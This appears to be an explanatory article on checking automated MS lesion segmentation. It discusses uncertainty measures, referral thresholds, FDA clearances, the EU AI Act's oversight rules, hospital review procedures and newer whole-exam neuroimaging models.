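Even a strict detector can miss a small artifact beside a lesion. If a ghost leaves a bright patch 10 mm across, the patch fills about 520 of the 1.6 million 1 mm voxels in a block, or 0.03%, and averaging over 27 blocks dilutes its effect further. The patch touches only about ten slices in each of the three directions, so it could change at most 30 of the 60 slice votes, which isn't a majority. The scan would pass, although the patch is big enough to count as a new lesion.

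Reviewers can also reject usable scans. *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation* (Shaw, Sudre and colleagues, 2021) shows two scans that trained analysts had rejected because of movement. The artifact crosses the brain in one scan, but in the other it lies at the bottom of the image and doesn't affect the brain, so software could have analysed the brain normally.

### Estimating uncertainty

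Software that checks a lesion mask has no expert's version to compare it with. Most methods therefore estimate the program's uncertainty by producing several predictions for the same scan and measuring how clear and consistent they are. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random share of its units each time. A deep ensemble runs several copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point.

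Either way, each voxel gets several lesion probabilities. If their average is p, the voxel's entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.98, it is 0.14.

High entropy can have two causes. If every run gives 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If half the runs give 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the entropy still 1, but the runs differ, which suggests that the network lacked suitable training examples. To separate the two causes, researchers calculate the entropy of each run and subtract the average of these values from the entropy of the averaged output. The difference is 0 in the first case and 0.53 in the second.

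Shaw and colleagues use a different method that needs only one run. Their network predicts a variance, σ², along with the label of each voxel, and the training penalty is roughly

error ÷ σ² + ½ log σ²

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a mistake, but the second term penalizes large variances. The network therefore learns to predict a large variance only where mistakes are likely. Shaw and colleagues also trained it to give separate variances for noise, blur, wraparound, spikes and movement. This could help a hospital decide what to do next, since noise may require an engineer while movement may require another scan. Some of the uncertainty from one artifact still shows up under another.

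### One score per scan

A brain scan has more than a million voxels, so the software must combine their entropies into one score to determine whether to refer the scan to a human. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* that the choice of voxels made a large difference for a program that outlines gliomas. They trained the program on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 from other collections, using 30 runs with a quarter of the units switched off. Two of the researchers work for GE HealthCare.

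The program produced bad masks, meaning those with a Dice score of 0.70 or below, in 17% of the test cases, or about 39 patients. In a random pair of one bad and one good mask, the bad one had the higher uncertainty 95% of the time. The average precision, which summarises how many of the most uncertain masks are bad, was 0.82, compared with about 0.17 for random sorting. An ensemble of five networks ranked bad masks above good ones about as well, and separating the two causes of entropy brought no clear benefit.

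These results come from averaging the entropy over the voxels the program marked as tumour. Including a margin of five voxels around the tumour worked about as well. Averaging over the whole brain gave a score with no clear relation to the Dice score. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues explain that most of the brain is obviously healthy, so including it in the average hides the uncertainty near the tumour.

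Tumour size probably adds to the problem. A tumour of 100,000 voxels with an average entropy of 0.1 contributes as much to the whole-brain average as one of 25,000 voxels with an average of 0.4. A good mask of the larger tumour could therefore get the same score as a bad mask of the smaller one.

Averaging inside the mask has a serious drawback for MS. If a program finds 20 old lesions and overlooks the only new one, the score covers only the 20 it found. If the program marks nothing, there are no voxels to average. This matters less for gliomas, which are so large that a program usually marks at least part of the tumour.

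A study of white matter patches in the brain shows how lesion size can distort such a score. *Automatic quality control framework for more reliable integration* (2021) combined the uncertainty of each scan into one number and identified failed masks with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.89. Unexpectedly, it rejected the masks with the lowest numbers. The likely reason is that uncertainty lay mostly along the borders of the patches, so scans with few or small patches had low totals, and small patches also tend to get low Dice scores. The number may therefore have partly reflected how much disease the patient had. A mask that missed most of the lesions in a badly affected patient would also get a low number, but one that included many false lesions might get a high number and pass.

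### The cost of referring scans to a human

Even with a good ranking, a hospital has to choose a threshold for review. In *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026) criticise current evaluations for ignoring the thresholds used in practice. A hospital can't tell from the glioma results, for example, how many masks its staff would have to review.

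Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, did set thresholds. They studied the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in 59 people, most of whom had dementia, milder memory problems or epilepsy. The hippocampus is normal anatomy, so segmenting it is much easier than finding MS lesions.

Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used three different programs to outline each hippocampus and measured uncertainty from the programs' combined output. An outline counted as failed if its Dice score was below 0.82 or its border was too far from the expert's. Entropy flagged 35% of the outlines and caught 91.7% of those with low Dice scores, but only 44.2% of its flags were correct. Variance, a simpler measure of how much the programs disagree, flagged about 26% of the outlines and caught 83% of those with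 low Dice scores, and about 35% of its flags were correct.

The table applies these rates to 100 outlines. The last row assumes 17 failures, the number implied by the entropy figures.

| Method of selection | Sent to a human | Failures among them | False alarms | Failures not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 35 | 15 | 20 | 1 or 2 |
| Variance | 26 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| Random choice | 35 | 6 | 29 | 11 |

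The variance figures imply only 11 failures in total, although both methods sorted the same outlines. The published percentages seem to be averages over three patient groups of different sizes, so multiplying them gives approximate counts.

If entropy is used to choose which outlines to review, staff check 35 of every 100. About 2% of the remaining 65 are failures, compared with about 17% of all outlines. At five minutes per review, checking 100 outlines takes about three hours instead of more than eight. The process is still far from fully automated. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues cite a study of heart scans in which up to 48% of the results needed review.

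The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every flagged failure. If they corrected only 80%, about three would remain, more than the one or two that the software never flagged. Automation bias could also make radiologists less careful with a scan that has passed the check.

Setting the thresholds also takes expert work. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues chose a separate one for each group of patients, using 30% of the outlines and the experts' versions of them. A hospital that wanted similar results would presumably have to annotate some of its own scans first, and might have to do so again after changing its scanner or software.

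### Uncertainty about single lesions

For MS follow-up, a score for each lesion would be more useful than one for the whole scan, because a treatment decision can depend on a single lesion. Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves*, distinguish errors in a lesion's outline from errors in detecting it, which lead to a wrong lesion count. They propose measures of lesion uncertainty that don't use the voxel values, such as how well the outlines from several networks overlap at that lesion.

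This avoids a problem with small lesions. Entropy is usually highest at a lesion's border, and a lesion 3 mm across is nearly all border. Its average entropy can be high even when every network finds it, because the networks disagree about the edge. A program that flagged lesions by average entropy would send the radiologist many real small lesions along with the false ones.

Molchanova and colleagues test uncertainty measures with error retention curves. The researcher replaces the software's predictions with the expert's answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracks how quickly the errors disappear. This simulates referral to a radiologist who is always right. If the measure is good, the first few replacements remove most of the errors. The group continued this work in *Structural based uncertainty in deep learning across anatomical scales* (2024), which examines whether uncertainty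 indicates errors in MS lesion masks at several anatomical scales.

Missed lesions are harder to flag because the mask contains nothing to score. A map of uncertainty across the whole brain can help if the network gave the lesion a probability just under the usual threshold, such as 0.4. The lesion then shows up as a bright area on the map, even though the mask leaves it out.

Philps, Valdes Hernandez and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty quantification for White Matter Hyperintensity segmentation detects silent failures* that uncertainty can expose silent failures (wrong results delivered without warning) in masks of white matter hyperintensities. But an uncertainty map can't reveal a lesion that the network misses with high confidence. If every run gives a faint lesion a probability of 0.02, its entropy is only 0.14 and it stays dark on the map. A radiologist who checked only the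 mask and the bright parts of the map would miss it.

### Artifacts and confident errors

The best evidence that uncertainty responds to real artifacts comes from healthy tissue. Shaw and colleagues used their network to outline grey matter in 40 scans that had failed visual quality control. A rater graded each resulting mask without seeing the scan or the uncertainty. Masks with worse grades generally had higher uncertainty from artifacts (rank correlation −0.745). The signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality, had almost no correlation with the grades.

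Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues found a weaker link in MR-ART, where uncertainty about the hippocampus rose with the severity of motion artifacts, but with correlations of only 0.30 to 0.36. Uncertainty did not differ significantly between scans of good and medium quality. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an output check shouldn't flag a good mask just because the scan is blurred, and Kemenczky and colleagues had found that movement barely changed the best networks' outlines of deep brain structures. MR-ART has no expert outlines of the hippocampus, so it can't be used to test whether the uncertainty was too low.

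The most dangerous errors have low uncertainty. Suppose a sharp piece of a ghost lies beside a ventricle and has the brightness, size and shape of an MS lesion. Thirty runs of one network may all give it a probability near 0.98, for an entropy of 0.14. The runs agree because the network was trained on scans in which bright ovals beside ventricles were lesions. Repeating the prediction can't reveal a mistake that the network makes every time. A motion detector that grades the whole scan might not help either, since the ghost may be too small to affect the grade. The artifact could pass both checks while a faint real lesion on the same scan gets flagged.

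A similar problem can arise when metal erases the signal. Healthy tissue is by far the most common label in training, so a network may confidently report no lesion where the image is simply dark. Shaw and colleagues observed something related under heavy noise, when their network's output reverted to patterns learned in training and its ordinary uncertainty went down. Only their separate estimate for artifacts could reveal the problem. They had trained it on simulated noise but did not simulate metal, and they warn that the estimates may be unreliable for kinds of images absent from the training data.

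A program can mistake an artifact for a lesion and still report high uncertainty. In the 2021 study of white matter patches, the experts had mistakenly labelled some artifacts as lesions. The network also marked them as lesions, but with high uncertainty. A reviewer who checked these uncertain results could have corrected both the network's output and the experts' labels. However, a test that used the experts' labels as the reference would have counted the warnings as false alarms.

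Programs with different designs and training may be less likely to share a mistake. When Maynord and colleagues tested four programs at 7 tesla, three marked the misplaced ear tissue as a lesion and one didn't. Counting each result as a vote gives p = 0.75 and an entropy of 0.81, high enough to attract attention. With only the three programs that marked it, the entropy would be 0. The four programs also disagreed about many real lesions and ordinary brain structures, so a hospital that reviewed every disagreement would catch the ear tissue but have many other spots to check.

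## What regulators, manufacturers and radiology bodies require

A hospital only partly decides how much checking it does, because regulators approve each product for a stated use. In the United States, companies usually bring lesion software to market through a 510(k) clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requires the company to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale, known as the predicate, but not that patients do better.

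### US clearances

The FDA (2023) cleared Pixyl.Neuro to label, display and measure brain structures and lesions. Mastilović and colleagues later tested the program's MS module. In its application summary, Pixyl describes the users as clinicians who treat neurological disorders, so a neurologist could use the program without a radiologist. The scans must be FLAIR or T1 images taken with specified protocols.

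Pixyl lists three safeguards: the program checks the contrast between tissues, it checks the scan protocol, and "Results must be reviewed by a trained physician". Human review is therefore part of the safety argument that the FDA accepted. But Pixyl doesn't define review, so a physician who just glances at the finished report might satisfy the requirement, as might one who compares every mark with the source images.

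The two automatic checks offer little protection against artifacts, because a ghost beside a ventricle does not change the protocol and does not change the overall contrast much. Pixyl also lists "artifact correction" as a processing step but does not name the artifacts, and the summary contains no warning about movement or metal.

The predicate, a program called NeuroQuant, has one more automatic check, which tests whether the scan lines up with its brain atlas. Pixyl left this check out, arguing that its alignment method is widely used and that it had trained its program on deliberately misaligned examples. That argument may well hold for alignment with the atlas, but it doesn't cover alignment between two scans of the same patient, where errors caused more than a quarter of the false new lesions in the French study.

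Pixyl tested the program on 238 sets of scans and reported average Dice scores of 0.80 and 0.73 for lesions, depending on the test data. When patients were scanned twice for comparison, the program's measurements of total lesion volume differed by an average of 0.199 ml (199 mm³), the volume of about 14 lesions 3 mm across. That difference is small for tracking total disease burden, but large enough to hide a new lesion at the reporting threshold. The summary does not include rates of false or missed new lesions.

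Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, has entries for several other products, including Siemens' AI-Rad Companion Brain MR, GBrain MRI, and icometrix's icobrain and icobrain aria.

| Product | Cleared use | Limits on scans or patients | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixyl.Neuro | Measuring brain structures and lesions | FLAIR or T1, specified protocols | Dice 0.80 and 0.73 for lesions |
| icobrain | Measuring brain structures | Same scanner, protocol and contrast when measuring change | – |
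| AI-Rad Companion Brain MR | Helping clinicians view and evaluate brain scans | – | Dice 0.59 and F1 0.71 for new or enlarged lesions |
| GBrain MRI | Measuring bright areas on FLAIR | Adults aged 21 or over, no earlier brain tumour or resection | Compared with expert outlines only |
| icobrain aria | Helping readers detect side effects of Alzheimer's drugs | Patients on anti-amyloid drugs | Sensitivity for swelling rose from 70.9% to 86.5% |

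These limits affect the use of the software in ordinary hospitals. If icobrain's users had the same mix of scans as the iQ-MS study, a fifth of their comparisons would fall outside the software's stated conditions because the scanner or its settings had changed. GBrain excludes patients with an earlier tumour or resection. Whatever the reason for this exclusion, it also rules out many people with blood, air or metal in the head.

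A cleared program can still leave the reviewer a lot of work. Siemens' F1 score of 0.71 could mean, for example, that 29 of every 100 marks are false and that the program misses 29 of every 100 real changes. According to Innolitics, Siemens took its pass mark for this test from the published literature, and the record does not include the number.

The FDA classes icobrain aria separately from the measuring programs, as software that helps readers detect and diagnose disease, and its maker reported how readers' sensitivity changed when they used it. The regulation for measuring software, which Innolitics also reproduces, covers image processing for "interpretation by a trained practitioner", and Pixyl's summary describes no test with readers. But a program that colours new lesions red helps the radiologist detect them, even if it is cleared for measurement. A company can therefore sell such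 a program without first testing whether radiologists notice its mistakes.

### What the companies advertise

Companies claim more in their publicity than in their applications to regulators. Medical Device Network describes Pixyl.Neuro as software to "identify, diagnose and monitor" neurological disorders, whereas the FDA cleared it to label, display and measure. The same article says the company developed the software to offer "peace of mind for 83% of stable MS MRI exams".

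In the French study, Pixyl without human review correctly classified only 27% of stable patients as stable, while radiologists who reviewed its marks did so for nearly all of them. A buyer should therefore ask whether the 83% refers to the program alone. The 27% and 83% may also come from different versions of the program or different kinds of patients.

*Pixyl Nets FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Brain MR Software* (2023), a company news release in Applied Radiology, reports that Pixyl improved detection rates by "up to 28%", citing a conference presentation. "Up to" gives the best result rather than the typical one. Software can also raise its detection rate by marking more spots, so the figure means little without the number of false marks.

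### European rules in December 2026

Commercial lesion software in the European Union needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The manufacturer has to state what the product is for, reduce its risks and warn users about those that remain. For software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent testing organisation called a notified body normally has to check this. The rules bind a hospital mainly through the manufacturer's instructions, so if a product is sold as an aid to the radiologist, that remains its intended purpose even if the hospital stops reviewing its results.

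The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which generally include medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the manufacturer to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a result or stop the system. The manufacturer must also enable users to stay aware of automation bias.

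Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risk, autonomy and context. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, and it does not require a radiologist to check every lesion mask. A company could conceivably comply with a program that refers only some scans to a radiologist, if medical device rules allowed that use.

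Awareness also seems unlikely to help much. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they had formed their own opinion first as when they hadn't, and a sentence in a manual is a weaker measure. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on manufacturers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Hospitals decide how many scans a radiologist reads per hour and whether the red marks appear before the plain images, and manufacturers can only recommend an arrangement.

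Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply in August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for high-risk duties on medical devices to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

A program already on the market by August 2028 will be subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which may include systems for public hospitals if the law treats those hospitals as authorities. A hospital could therefore keep using an old program for years without the safeguards of Article 14, while a new competing program would need them.

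The AI Act's training duty has applied since February 2025. It first required companies and hospitals to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but the July amendment softened this to taking measures that support such knowledge. A short course on how ghosting and flow artifacts cause errors in lesion software would be one sensible way for a radiology department to comply.

The 2028 date may not hold either, because a separate reform of the device rules, already opened by the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), would also change the AI Act's list of covered products. The July amendment exempted machinery but not medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to devices, with one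 combined assessment for the Act and the device rules.

On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements from the two laws and have the Commission write rules specifically for medical AI. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which would address part of the legal criticism above. The full Parliament should vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow.

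TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the objection has some merit, because if the new device rules drop Article 14 without an equivalent, they would not mention automation bias.

### Review in a hospital

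None of these rules explains how to review a lesion mask, and the German neuroradiology guidelines don't yet recommend commercial AI tools for general use in MS. Hospitals that use them anyway have to write their own procedure, as Greifswald did. A full review of an MS follow-up scan goes roughly like this:

1. Check that the program received the right sequences and that movement, metal or wraparound hasn't spoiled them.
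2. Lay the mask over the source images and scroll through the whole brain, including the parts without marks.
3. Look for each doubtful spot on a second sequence.
4. Compare the same place on the earlier scan, after checking that the two scans line up.
5. Correct the mask, reject single marks or discard the whole result.
6. Write and sign the report, with the radiologist's own count if it differs from the software's.

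A radiologist can reject a result by editing the mask, which changes the lesion count and volume, or by leaving the mask alone and omitting those measurements from the report. Omitting them is much faster, since correcting a single FLAMeS mask takes 5 to 10 minutes, and it protects the neurologist who reads only the signed report.

But the wrong mask stays in the system. Pixyl.Neuro can send its overlays and measurements to the hospital's image archive, where a neurologist may open them without knowing that the radiologist rejected them. The software also compares results with earlier scans. Suppose last year's mask contained 5,000 mm³ of real lesions and an 80 mm³ ghost counted as a lesion. This year the ghost is gone and the patient has a new 60 mm³ lesion. The total falls from 5,080 to 5,060 mm³ and the number of lesions stays the same, so the patient looks stable.

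Editing last year's mask would have prevented this only if the program reuses the stored mask. A program that reanalyses both scans each time will mark the ghost on the old scan again. The hospital therefore has to know how its product handles corrections, and a radiologist who rejects a result should record that next to the software's output as well as in the report.

Users' opinions make it hard to infer how often radiologists reject results. The Danish neuroradiologists, for example, found mdbrain helpful in most cases, although many of its flags were false when compared with their own unaided readings. A hospital could measure rejections directly by comparing the software's original lesion count with the count in each signed report. The difference would include both software errors that the radiologist caught and correct marks that the radiologist wrongly rejected, so someone would have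 to recheck a sample to tell the two apart.

### Keeping the radiologist

The best reason to keep a radiologist is that they can obtain information the program lacks. They can check a second sequence, ask whether the patient has a dental brace, or have the technician repeat a scan with the encoding directions swapped. Someone also has to notice incidental findings. If radiologists stopped opening the scans that iQ-MS cleared, then for every 1,000 patients they would save about 70 hours, at five minutes a scan, but miss roughly 90 incidental findings.

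Responsibility is another reason for human review, though a more awkward one. When a radiologist signs the report, the patient and the neurologist know who made the judgment and whom to ask about it. If software clears a scan alone, the hospital, the manufacturer and the doctor who ordered the scan can each blame the others. But a signature means little when the radiologist had no time to check the result. The radiologist is then blamed for an error they had little chance of catching, while the manufacturer can still cite the review as a safeguard.

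One argument for narrower review is that there are too few people to do it. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2026), in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, describe rising demand for MRI, longer waits for results and exhausted physicians, with the worst effects in poor and rural areas. Where nobody can read a scan for weeks, requiring review may leave patients without a result. Human review is also imperfect, and routine reports in the iQ-MS study missed far more activity than the software did.

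A shortage of radiologists is a reason for using software to prioritise the scans they read, and human misses are a reason for adding software to the radiologist's reading. Neither justifies removing the radiologist from scans that the software cleared, unless the software can also detect spoiled images and diseases it wasn't built to measure.

### Models that read the whole examination

Some newer models cover many diseases. Lyu and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained one, called Prima, on more than 220,000 MRI studies and tested it on more than 30,000 studies over a year, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New AI-Powered Model Shows Promise in Reading and Diagnosing from Brain MRIs* (2026). Prima covered over 50 diagnoses, reached an accuracy of up to 97.5% and did better than the other AI models in the comparison. It also judged how urgently each patient needed attention.

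This test is much larger than any test of the MS product, and it weakens the objection that software only detects what it was built to measure. A model like Prima could run beside lesion software and flag the meningioma that iQ-MS does not report. But 97.5% is the best figure, and accuracy means little for a rare disease, because a program that never reports the disease is almost always right. A diagnosis for the whole examination also doesn't show a neurologist whether a patient with known MS has one more lesion than last year.

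The same laboratory has since built models that come closer to this question. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao et al., 2026) introduced NeuroVFM in July, and *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao et al., 2026) introduced Neuro-VL in November. Neuro-VL, trained on nearly a million MRI and CT studies, answers questions about a scan in ordinary language, writes reports and compares current scans with earlier ones. It scored an average of 23 percentage points higher than NeuroVFM across 17 groups of test questions, so a judgment about what these models can't do may be out of date within months.

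Neuro-VL correctly answered 87.5% of multiple-choice questions about changes between two scans and 96.9% of questions about the course of the disease. Zhao and colleagues took the correct answers from radiologists' reports, so the answer key would omit any new lesion that the radiologist overlooked, and a model that found it could be marked wrong.

Small lesions got little attention in the tests. From public collections that came with lesion outlines, Zhao and colleagues used only patients whose lesion volume was above the collection's median, to make the answers less ambiguous. Neuro-VL's estimates of brain tumour size were off by an average of 7 to 9 mm in each direction. That is more than twice the width of an MS lesion at the reporting threshold, so the model can't replace a mask for measuring such lesions.

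Leading questions had little effect on Neuro-VL. On 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal, it avoided claiming a significant abnormality in 96.1% of cases when the question was neutral and 95.6% when the question assumed there was one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 87.7% to 64.1%. Resistance to leading questions is useful in a hospital, where a request form often contains the referring doctor's guess. Neuro-VL still made a false claim of disease in about four in 100 normal studies, and it has not yet been tested on scans selected for artifacts.

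Reviewing a written answer is also harder than reviewing a mask, which a radiologist can lay over the image. Early versions of Neuro-VL described findings on diffusion scans they had not been given. Zhao and colleagues reduced this by making the model list the available scans and their quality before explaining its reasoning. They caution that the stated reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They tested the model only on past scans. A study of clinicians working with it is under way, and the researchers want further trials and physician oversight before hospitals rely on it.

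### Why a heart is easier

The strongest evidence for leaving measurements uncorrected comes from heart MRI. In a 2026 test, software measured heart function in 27,382 patients without manual correction, and errors occurred in about 1% of them (roughly 270 people). That is a much better record than that of Pixyl, a lesion program.

But measuring a heart is a more forgiving task. A standard measure is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat:

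(volume when full − volume after contraction) ÷ volume when full

Volumes of 150 ml and 60 ml give a result of 60%. If the software overestimates the smaller volume by 1 ml, the result falls to 59.3%, and no doctor would change the treatment. But 1 ml is the combined volume of about 70 MS lesions 3 mm across, any one of which can matter.

The chamber's position is also predictable, like that of the deep brain structures in the nodding experiment, whereas a new lesion may be anywhere or absent. Heart measurements can also be roughly checked against each other, because the left and right chambers should pump about the same amount per beat unless the patient has a leaking valve or an abnormal connection. A large mismatch therefore suggests an error or a disease that needs attention anyway. A count of new lesions can't be checked against another number from the same scan.
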